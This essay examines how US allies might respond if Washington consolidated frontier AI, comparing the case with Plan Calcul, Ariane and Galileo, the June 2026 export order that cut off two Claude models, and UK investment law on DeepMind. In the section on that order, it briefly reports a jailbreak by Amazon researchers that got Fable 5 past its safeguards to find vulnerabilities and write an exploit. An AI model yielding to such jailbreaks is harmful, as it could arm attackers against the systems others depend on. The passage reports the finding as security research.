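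Then Europa II exploded in November 1971, and governments canceled the program in April 1973. France proposed a simpler replacement, later named Ariane, and offered to pay for most of it. West Germany preferred to work with NASA on Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly inside the Shuttle, and Britain wanted a maritime communications satellite. Ministers met in Brussels on July 12, 1973, but reached no agreement. Charles Hanin, the Belgian minister who chaired the meeting, adjourned it until July 31 and then saw each delegation in private, because none would concede anything in front of the others. NASA had set a deadline of August 15 for a decision on Spacelab, and Hanin later thanked God that the Americans had been so selfish. The ministers agreed to fund all three projects or none. By Venditti's figures, France took 59.5 percent of the shares in Ariane, West Germany 19.6 percent and Britain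 2.4 percent.

*The genesis of Ariane 1*, a history by the rocket's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, attributes Europe's resolve to build a launcher to the conditions on Symphonie, which it calls a "draconian non-compete clause". ESA's *The origins of Ariane* (2009) quotes a similar explanation from Hanin, that the Americans wanted European satellites to serve only Europe and that this was unacceptable.

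Venditti describes several motives. European firms wanted a share of the contracts for communications satellites, governments wanted to break an American monopoly in a technology with obvious uses, and prestige mattered, especially to the French. France also had engineers who had spent years on Europa and didn't want to waste the work. The behavior of the other governments is the best evidence against a single cause. West Germany had faced the same conditions on Symphonie as France, yet by the end of 1972 its delegates were calling a European rocket uneconomic. Britain had argued since 1966 that using American launchers made more sense.

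Europe might still not have built Ariane without the restriction. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, believed that France could never have won agreement on the rocket if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions. In a 1974 memorandum prepared for Nixon and quoted by Venditti, American officials similarly suggested that a more generous launch policy might weaken European interest in Ariane and possibly get it canceled. The United States launched the first Symphonie that December, after France and West Germany had confirmed that it was experimental. By then the Europeans had been paying for Ariane for more than a year.

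Ariane first flew on December 24, 1979, less than six and a half years after the Brussels agreement. Encyclopedia Astronautica puts its development cost at about 2 billion euros in 1986 prices. Ariane's designers avoided relying on technical breakthroughs and drew on Diamant, a small French rocket already in service, partly because Europa had suffered cost overruns.

Ariane succeeded commercially partly because of an American mistake. NASA planned to capture up to 75 percent of the launch market and used that goal to help justify 24 Shuttle flights a year by 1990 (Strand, 2012). The United States had also suspended production of two of its conventional rockets. When the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, NASA could hope for at most 18 flights a year and needed most of them for government payloads. Satellite owners had few alternatives to Ariane, and *ESA Nations Ask What Comes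 After Ariane* (Marsh) attributed the rocket's lead largely to the Shuttle's problems. But the lead lasted long after 1986, and in 1995 Arianespace, which sells the launches, held about 60 percent of world orders, according to ESA's *The Launcher Programme*. Production and launches of the first four versions of Ariane had brought in about three times what governments spent to develop them.

### Galileo

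GPS belongs to the US military, which deliberately degraded the civilian signal until May 2000. Washington had not cut off European users, but it could have, and Europe built Galileo both as a precaution and to make money. Gleason (2009), in *Galileo*, weighs power, pride and profit as explanations for the program. Profit and independence overlapped to some extent, because a promise that no foreign military could switch the service off was a selling point. European Sources Online called Galileo's independence vital to its commercial edge over GPS.

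In December 2001, days before European transport ministers were due to decide on funding for Galileo, US deputy defense secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote to their countries' defense ministers. He asked them to keep future Galileo signals out of the frequencies that GPS would use for its new military signal, the M-code, and to tell the transport ministers about his concerns, according to SpaceDaily's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts*. In a war, the United States would want to jam every satellite navigation signal an enemy could use while its own forces kept using the M-code. It could not jam a Galileo signal on the M-code's frequencies without also jamming the M-code.

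The ministers failed to agree on December 7. The European Commission complained of "unjustified US action" in a note Times Higher Education published as *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*, but thought the two sides could find a solution. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned Galileo and other space projects. In The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*, General Richard Myers, the highest-ranking US officer, replied that the American objections were purely about security. The project was then expected to cost €3.4 billion, and the ministers approved the money in March 2002. American pressure had clearly annoyed some of them, but it's hard to tell whether it changed any votes.

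The Commission was soon ready to compromise. Wastnage reported that it would probably change the frequency of the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal for police and security services that overlapped with the M-code. Talks broke down again in early 2004 over the open signal. According to Times Higher Education (2004), the EU wanted a version that gave users the best accuracy, and the Americans objected that it would also interfere with the M-code.

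The two sides signed an agreement that June. The EU moved its encrypted signal away from the M-code and accepted the less precise design for its open signal. GPS would adopt the same design, so that one receiver could easily use both systems. The United States stopped opposing Galileo, and its forces kept the ability to jam Galileo over a battlefield. The Space Review, in an article very hostile to France, described the agreement as an American effort to limit the damage once Washington realized that the Europeans would probably build the system. The EU got most of what it wanted, because the United States could not turn Galileo off for Europe's airports or banks.

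Galileo took far longer to build and cost far more than planned. Private companies were supposed to pay for most of the satellites, but their consortium collapsed in 2007 and the EU took over the funding. Galileo began its first public services in December 2016, almost fifteen years after the ministers' decision. By then the cost was on course to reach about €10 billion, roughly three times the 2001 figure.

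### Why Ariane and Galileo survived

Plan Calcul delivered the fastest of the three programs but was the only one that failed. The delay mattered less than how much the American product had changed in the meantime.

| Program | Decision | Working product | What the Americans offered by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Calcul | July 1966 | Iris 80 computer, 1971 | IBM's successor to the series that the Iris 80 matched |
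| Ariane | July 1973 | First launch, December 1979 | Rockets much like those of 1973, and a Shuttle that had not flown |
| Galileo | March 2002 | First public services, December 2016 | GPS, with better accuracy but the same basic service |

It also mattered whether anyone had a use for a product that was slightly behind the best. If a conventional rocket puts a satellite into the right orbit, the satellite's owner doesn't care whether a more advanced vehicle exists. The Shuttle was far more advanced than Ariane but worse at launching satellites on time. Being slightly behind matters even less in navigation, because a phone can combine signals from GPS and Galileo and gets a better fix from more satellites. When Galileo failed for most of a week in July 2019, receivers fell back on GPS. Being behind mattered much more for computers in the 1970s. A company usually bought one make of mainframe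 and wrote its software to suit it, so a French machine had to be good enough to justify rewriting that software.

All three programs had some guaranteed customers, which suggests that public orders alone are not enough. In 1971, European governments agreed to prefer a European launcher if it cost no more than 125 percent of the price of a foreign one, and to pay its full cost if the United States refused a launch. Even so, they had too few satellites to keep a production line busy. According to a first-person account of Arianespace's founding in Via Satellite (2026), the company therefore had to sell worldwide, and an Intelsat order in 1977, two years before the first flight, made the idea believable. Between 1989 and 1994, 70 to 80 percent of Ariane's flights were commercial.

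Galileo doesn't need to sell its open signal, because taxpayers pay for the satellites and anyone can use the signal for free. The EU has also required emergency-call systems in new cars, and later new smartphones, to be able to receive it. CII had the French state as a customer but little protection in the private market. The American export ban covered only computers for nuclear weapons work, so a French bank or carmaker could still buy from IBM. CII therefore had to compete with the best American products everywhere except at the nuclear weapons laboratory, which needed a more powerful computer than CII could make.

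Reliance on American technology hurt CII most. It started from a licensed design, and much of its later development depended on the pace of the American industry. Ariane, by contrast, used engines and experience that France already had. Galileo's weak point was the radio spectrum. It needed American cooperation to avoid interference and made concessions for it in the 2004 agreement.

Ariane's later history supports the argument about speed. Ariane did well while rockets changed slowly, but in the 2010s the American company SpaceX began landing and reusing its boosters, and prices fell. *Ariane 1 à 4*, from the French space agency CNES, notes that Ariane's engineering and business model had to adapt. Europe decided on a new version, Ariane 6, in 2014, but it did not fly until 2024. Meanwhile, Dubois reported in *Vega And Ariane 6 Woes Drive European Space Launch Crisis* that a smaller European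 rocket, Vega C, had failed on its first commercial flight. In 2024 the EU paid SpaceX to launch four satellites for Galileo, the system Europe had built to avoid depending on American navigation.

### The same conditions for frontier AI

Frontier AI looks much more like computers in 1970 than like rockets in 1973 in how fast it changes, because developers replace their best models within months. It also resembles computers in its dependence on foreign parts. An allied developer would rely on American chips and might well start from somebody else's open-weight model, as CII started from the Sigma 7. Starting that way would save time at first, but it would not teach the developer how to train the next model.

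Being slightly behind would probably hurt an AI developer less than it hurt CII, because a company can use two models side by side and switch between them without rewriting all its software. A ministry could keep an allied model for confidential work, or as a backup, and buy the American one for everything else. People use Galileo in much the same way, although its open signal is free and a model costs money to run.

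Whether an allied rival found customers would depend largely on Washington. If a consolidated US program refused to serve allied companies at all, the rival would gain the home market that CII never had. If the program sold reliable access at a good price, most of those companies would buy it, leaving the rival with ministries and armed forces. The American officials who considered undercutting Ariane in 1974 understood this. Exclusion would be more likely to create a new Western competitor than a generous offer would. But generous terms only work if buyers trust them to last, and the State Department had reversed its position on Intelsat votes in four months.

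## The June 2026 US order that cut foreigners off from two Claude models

On the evening of Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two newest Claude models. Within hours, Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Commerce dropped the requirement 18 days later. European ministers had years to argue and change their minds during the disputes over Ariane and Galileo, but allied governments had no such time before this cutoff. The US government had not merged any developers, but this was the closest US allies had come to being shut out of frontier AI.

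### From release to recall

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, which lets selected organizations look for flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the project by early June. Some members were foreign. Reuters reported that Anthropic had already given Mythos to organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare bodies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*).

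The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made the government's case that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export control was a last resort (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and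 found that all could produce the same exploit.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models stayed available. The next day a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the text was not public until Bloomberg published it on June 16. Allied governments therefore spent four days responding to an order they had not read, unless Washington had shown it to them privately.

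| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic releases it to a small group of Glasswing members |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | Commerce lets approved US organizations have it back |
| June 30 | Commerce ends the license requirement | Commerce ends the license requirement |
| July 1 | Back for users worldwide | Anthropic announces that access is restored, but the EU's cybersecurity agency still has none |
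| September | | The EU's cybersecurity agency receives it |

Mythos 5 was the first of the two models to return, but only for approved US organizations. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement. In practice, these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees, but foreign companies remained cut off.

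On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, although it blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to future models and a significant amount of compute for testing.

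Even then, foreign members of Glasswing did not all get Mythos 5 back at once. On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend access to its international partners. A day later the European Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited but did not yet have "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA got the model in September, when Anthropic already had a newer one. It isn't clear whether the US government or Anthropic caused the delay.

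### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export controls normally cover listed items. The Claude models were not on the list, so Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously do without one. Commerce had often used such letters to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

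The Commerce Department cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, which seems a weak reason to cut off users such as a British hospital. The order applied to any company incorporated abroad and to everyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident.

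Commerce treated access by people outside the United States as an ordinary export. For access by foreigners inside the country, it relied on the "deemed export" rule, which covers technology released to them there. Under Commerce's reading, if a German researcher in San Francisco opened Fable 5, Anthropic had exported it to Germany.

The legal dispute is over what, if anything, Anthropic exports when someone uses its model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the weights are the clearest fit, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a question, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's own foreign staff. The model's answers might also qualify, because US rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some answers could help someone build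 a cyberweapon. But Commerce restricted the models as a whole without specifying any kind of answer.

The government's case is weakest on access itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce did not treat remote use of software as an export in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

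Commerce could reply that access can give away the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters with a comparison to ordinary software. With a lot of effort, engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes that version. If the risk of reconstruction doesn't make sharing that version a controlled release, it's hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a model one.

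On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later. The order's weak legal basis had not protected anyone in the meantime, because Anthropic complied on the first evening.

Legal limits of this kind would help allies even less under a consolidated program. Commerce needed a theory of exports because a private company owned the models and wanted to sell access to foreigners. If the US government ran the models, it could refuse foreigners access without such a theory.

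The order also needed approval from very few officials. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but they don't have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. The State Department, which deals with allied governments, therefore had no formal say in an order that affected all of them.

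The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that this might keep researchers away from the model whose safeguards they needed to repair, and that a lasting rule would make it hard for American developers to hire abroad. Commerce conceded part of the point two weeks later, when it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5. Its letter didn't mention Fable 5, so for another four days they still needed a license for that version, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. The episode suggests that a US program would quickly exempt foreign staff it needed, and could do so without any agreement with their home governments.

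### What allied governments did

The European Commission responded on Sunday, June 14. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that models like these raise serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission announced no countermeasure, but it used the episode to argue for more technological sovereignty, for which it had published a package of proposals on June 3. Regnier later appealed for better treatment from Washington, saying "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*).

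Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, was milder. In Ireland the same day, he blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). In his view, the mistake would be to learn nothing from the shutdown and fail to diversify. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Carney later compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, because critical infrastructure had come to depend on a single provider.

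Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, requested a "carve-out" for British citizens and companies, according to the New York Post's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). An unnamed US official told the paper that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical". An unnamed source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of a British exemption, and other outlets repeated the quote. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relays The Telegraph's report that officials suggested any relaxation would more likely apply to everyone, which is what happened on June 30.

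British ministers took a different line at home, telling the House of Lords on June 16 that the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to both models before release. They also cited £1.6 billion for British AI firms and hardware, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Early access had helped the institute look for risks, but it did not protect Britain when Washington cut everyone off three days after the launch.

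President Emmanuel Macron of France, who hosted the G7 summit in Evian, made the most public protest on its last day, June 17. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognized the dangers of frontier models but criticized their response as "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026). Asked whether the allies had requested access, Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep cutting-edge AI to itself. He warned that American developers might lose value if Washington could cut off their customers at will. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

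Other French politicians went further. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Gabriel Attal, from Macron's own party, and Jordan Bardella, from the far right, both called for AI sovereignty, according to Shamir (2026) in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*. These were partly campaign statements, since a presidential election is due in 2027, but candidates who agree on little else had all concluded that French voters would want AI sovereignty.

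The most noticed German reaction came from Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who wanted the EU to pool compute with other middle powers. It's hard to find a comparable statement from the federal government. Japan was at Evian as a G7 member and South Korea as a guest, but the main press accounts of the allied complaints don't give either government's view. They may have minded less, or preferred to complain in private. Reuters' sources said representatives of several unnamed countries raised the issue with the Americans.

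Singapore, a close US partner but not a treaty ally, had one of the calmest responses. An opposition member of parliament asked what strategy the government had for keeping access to frontier AI and how far behind the frontier it was willing to be. MDDI (2026), the country's digital ministry, replied on July 7 that such models were "helpful for specific use cases". This was a much more modest description than Philippe's comparison with electricity, and perhaps closer to how most ministries used AI at the time.

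### The Evian summit

G7 leaders met in Evian from June 15 to 17, and the order came up before the formal session on AI. At the opening dinner on Monday, officials discussed, mainly with Lutnick, a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The Financial Times first reported the idea. Three diplomatic sources then spoke to Reuters, and one said the partners could be countries or companies.

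These two versions would put allies in different positions. A government can negotiate over and defend its country's status as a trusted partner, but its foreign ministry has little role if Washington approves companies one by one, and each company then has reason to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department. Sources quoted in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) argued for the scheme as a way to stay ahead of China. Macron pushed for it at the summit and discussed options directly with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

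On Wednesday the leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies, including Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, also attended and told Politico afterwards that the suspension "wasn't addressed head-on". He had instead raised the interdependence of supply chains. Trump called the meeting great and said the talks with Anthropic were "going fine". Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) describes a cooperative mood, with the participants mostly united by fear of China. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, spoke of shared security interests and did not publicly complain about the ban.

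The leaders agreed on very little about access. In their joint statement, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Macron announced a platform for democracies to define standards for frontier models, with a ministerial meeting planned for September. The trusted-partner scheme was still under discussion.

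Nine days later Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" in the letter that released Mythos 5. An executive order of June 2 had already told officials to work with developers to choose "trusted partners" for early access to new models. Allied leaders had asked at the summit to be included, but the organizations Lutnick approved were US companies and agencies.

### How the reactions fit the six responses

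In June, governments mostly bargained for partnership or tried to buy access again. Macron and the Commission wanted a standing arrangement, while Starmer wanted an exemption. They had little to offer in return. Britain in 1946 had uranium that the American program was short of, whereas allies in 2026 appealed mostly to friendship, the common danger from China and the commercial interests of American companies. Mensch hinted at a tougher approach in his remark about supply chains, but no leader is reported to have threatened to withhold anything.

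Support for building an allied rival grew, though mostly for plans that already existed. The EU's package and Britain's £500 million fund for home-grown developers both predated the order. France's promise of more money was the main new step. Some people doubted that Europe should try to match the American frontier at all. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Fortune that if the gap was only a few percentage points, closing it might not justify the cost, and suggested smaller models that need less power and fewer chips.

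No government seems to have responded by turning to open-weight models, although one of them, Kimi K2.7, was free to download and could match what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report, according to Anthropic's own tests. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that the Claude models were only an incremental advance over Kimi and other rivals. But Kimi comes from China, and leaders who had just agreed to band together against China would have found it hard to recommend it to their hospitals.

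The standards discussed at Evian come closest to international limits, but they would not have stopped the United States from building anything. Macron wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian states. Altman proposed an international forum to set accepted testing standards. Mensch suspected that American companies would write the standards and then export them, which would give Washington more influence over allied developers.

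The order concerned the use of two models. Commerce did not try to absorb a foreign firm or laboratory, so no ally had to decide whether to block a transfer.

### How much the 18 days can show

Allies may have done so little because waiting did them little harm. Within days Trump was describing the talks as going well, and on June 19 he told Axios that Anthropic was not a national-security threat (Bloomberg, *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026). Foreign customers could meanwhile use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model. A consolidated program would remove the OpenAI alternative. The calm tone at Evian would be much more surprising if foreigners had lost access to all the leading American models in June with no end in sight.

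Allied governments could also treat the order as part of a domestic quarrel. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Defense chief Pete Hegseth celebrated the ban online. The administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other comparably capable models. This makes it harder to predict how allied governments would respond to a deliberate, permanent American policy of exclusion.

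The ban probably ended sooner because Americans lost access too. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a bipartisan group of House members wanted to know whether other companies should expect the same treatment, as Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. In Rozenshtein's view, the government also had its own reason to settle, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. None of this depended on Starmer or Macron, although Macron's warning about the value of American companies touched on the same concern. A US program that checked its users' nationality could keep Americans connected, which would remove most of the domestic pressure. Access was split in a similar way for the four days after June 26, when approved American organizations had Mythos 5 and allied ones didn't.

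There is little evidence on whether allies would race to build their own frontier AI. Eighteen days was far too short to found a frontier developer, and none of the governments did, but it became easier for a minister to defend spending on one. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto describes members as cooperating with Washington while also spending money to depend on it less, and doubts whether they can keep doing both. Much depends on whether they kept spending after July 1, when Fable 5 was back and the emergency was over.

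American officials kept the power they had used. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process for new models. OpenAI had already limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the administration's request, without any public order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the lifting of the controls another major change after weeks of flip-flopping. An ally planning a hospital system or a cyber defense would have to allow for another reversal.

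In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable American organizations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the FT's account that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not explain why. British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist. Three months earlier, the British government had cited the institute's early access to models as evidence of how seriously it took AI security.

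## Britain and Google DeepMind's London operation

If the US government merged the country's frontier AI developers, Britain would probably be the first ally that had to decide whether to let a laboratory be absorbed into the US program. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, grew out of a London company and still has much of its staff there. But the British government owns no part of it, and the executive who has run Gemini since August 2026 works in California.

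### What Britain has

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million. Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, kept running it from London, and in recent years DeepMind took charge of the other AI work at Alphabet, Google's parent company. ThePrint's *London’s DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg column, describes the sale as an American takeover that became a British one inside the company.

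That arrangement ended on August 5, 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and Gemini, and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu has worked at DeepMind for 13 years but moved to Google's base in Mountain View during the past year. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that oversight of Gemini moved with him, so the announcement partly formalized a change that had already happened.

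Google says Hassabis wanted more time for science. The company also had reasons to tighten control. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and Nolan lists several senior people who left, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who went to Anthropic.

The main reaction in London was regret. The Financial Times reported "shockwaves" in the King's Cross office, according to the column in ThePrint. The columnist thought it unfair to criticize Alphabet, which had paid for the right to run the company, but worried that other well-paid jobs tend to follow the top one. The column also suggests how much Britain gave up. If DeepMind accounted for just 1 percent of Alphabet's value, it would be worth roughly $44 billion, which is about 80 times the purchase price and more than any British government could easily afford.

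Alphabet discloses little about how many people in London work on Gemini, or where it keeps the model's weights and the compute that trains it. The weights and compute are probably mostly in the United States, though Google may run copies of the model in Europe to serve customers there. Location matters because British law has much more force over computers in Britain than over those in the United States.

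### An order to move Gemini

If Washington used the Defense Production Act in the way Hastings-Woodhouse sketched and ordered Alphabet to move Gemini development into the US program, Alphabet would receive the order in California. Pichai and Kavukcuoglu could carry out most of it without anyone in London, because they control Gemini's budget, compute and the accounts researchers use to access the code. A year earlier, the head of the unit would have been a British citizen in London, who could at least have warned ministers or delayed.

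The first sign in London would probably be researchers losing access to Gemini. Google could lock them out within hours, and if the program were classified, it would have to lock out anyone without an American security clearance. British ministers might learn of the order from staff who had lost access.

The London company would still exist and belong to Alphabet. It could continue work outside the program, such as drug discovery or weather forecasting, but Alphabet could tell it to hand over anything it held on Gemini. Its directors have duties to the company under British law and might refuse to approve the transfer, but Alphabet, as sole shareholder, could replace them.

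Much would depend on who owned the intellectual property. If an American part of Google already owned the code and patents, no legal transfer out of Britain would be needed. If the London company owned some of them, it would have to sell or license them to the program, and British ministers could examine that transaction. The weights are the easiest asset to move, because Google can copy them in a few hours and leave the original in place.

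The program would treat most of the London staff as foreigners. It could offer visas, clearances and jobs in California to the people it needed most, much as Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks into the June ban. The rest might be kept on for other research or lose their jobs, although British law requires employers to consult for at least 45 days before dismissing 100 or more people.

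British customers would keep access to Gemini for as long as the US government let Google serve them. A hospital or ministry could sue if the service stopped, but contracts often excuse suppliers from liability when a government order prevents delivery, and damages wouldn't restore access to the model.

### What the National Security and Investment Act could reach

Britain's main legal tool is its foreign-investment screening law, the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*. Ministers can use it only if they reasonably suspect a national security risk from a "trigger event", in which somebody gains control of a company or asset with a British connection. They can block new deals and unwind completed ones, but the act exempts deals completed before November 12, 2020, including Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. Britain would therefore need a new trigger event to use the act.

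A purchase of shares would be the simplest case. According to the UK government's guidance, *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*, a buyer gains control when its stake or votes pass 25, 50 or 75 percent. AI is one of 17 sensitive sectors in which the buyer has to notify the government and wait for approval, and a purchase without approval is void. These rules would apply if a US program bought the London company, and also if it bought most of Alphabet, because they cover control held through an unbroken chain of majority stakes. The 5 percent stakes that Sam Altman proposed would fall well below the first threshold, but ministers could still intervene if a small stake gave Washington "material influence" over the company's policy.

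An order under the Defense Production Act is harder to classify, since no shares change hands. Under the guidance, a person counts as having a majority stake in a company if they "actually exercise" dominant influence or control over it. British lawyers could argue that a government that tells Alphabet what to build, for whom and with which chips has that kind of influence, and has therefore gained indirect control of the London subsidiary. Alphabet's lawyers would reply that the British act requires someone to acquire a right or interest in a company, and that a government has always had the power to give orders under its own laws. The British argument looks plausible but uncertain, and a court would need time to settle it.

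Ministers would probably do better to concentrate on assets. The act covers ideas, information and techniques of economic value, and lists source code, algorithms and software as examples. It doesn't name model weights, but they fit the description. Under the act, someone gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets them use it, or direct its use, more than before. A contract that let the program use Gemini could therefore be a trigger event even if Alphabet still owned everything.

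The asset can also be abroad, provided someone uses it for activities in Britain or to supply people there. Gemini meets that condition while London researchers work on it and British customers pay for it. If Washington cut off both groups before a transfer, the weights in American data centers might no longer meet the condition, which could weaken Britain's case against the transfer. The act would also do little about the next Gemini if the program trained it from scratch in the United States and never offered it to anyone in Britain.

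Nobody has to tell the government about a transfer of assets, so ministers would have to notice it themselves. They could "call in" the transaction for a full assessment, even while the parties were still negotiating. To call in a completed transfer, they have six months from the day they learn of it, and no more than five years from the day it happened.

The normal process can take 21 weeks or more. Ministers have 30 working days to review a notified deal, then 30 more to assess it, which they can extend by 45. The clock stops during the assessment whenever they demand information. But as soon as they call a deal in, they can issue an interim order that bars the parties from transferring assets. If they acted on the first reports of an American plan, they might get an order in place before Google handed over anything still in London.

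Google would have reason to obey a British order because it does a great deal of business in Britain. But it would also be under an American order to do the opposite, and its headquarters and most of its data centers and senior executives are in the United States. It would probably obey Washington and fight the British penalties in court. British ministers could order the parties to reverse a completed transfer, but nobody could prove that the US program had deleted every copy of the weights.

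Calling in the transfer would be a large political step, because the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* requires ministers to notify the acquirer, in this case the US government, and so to say in effect that American control might endanger British security. They could keep it quiet, since they don't routinely publish call-ins and have to announce only a final order. The act is therefore more useful for bargaining than for blocking. Ministers could call in the transfer, negotiate for several months and clear it on conditions, such as continued service to British hospitals or a guaranteed role for British researchers. These conditions would need precise wording, because pledges of this kind usually expire or leave room for evasion, according to the column in ThePrint, which cites SoftBank's promise to add jobs in Cambridge when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016.

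Britain may also loosen its law on internal reorganizations. Moving a subsidiary from one part of a corporate group to another can currently require approval even when the ultimate owner stays the same. Alphabet might have to make such a move to separate its Gemini work from the rest. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes that the government intends to stop requiring notification of certain internal reorganizations. The change is meant to reduce companies' paperwork, but it could deprive Britain of early warning of a move like Alphabet's.

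### Export controls, the memorandum and the London staff

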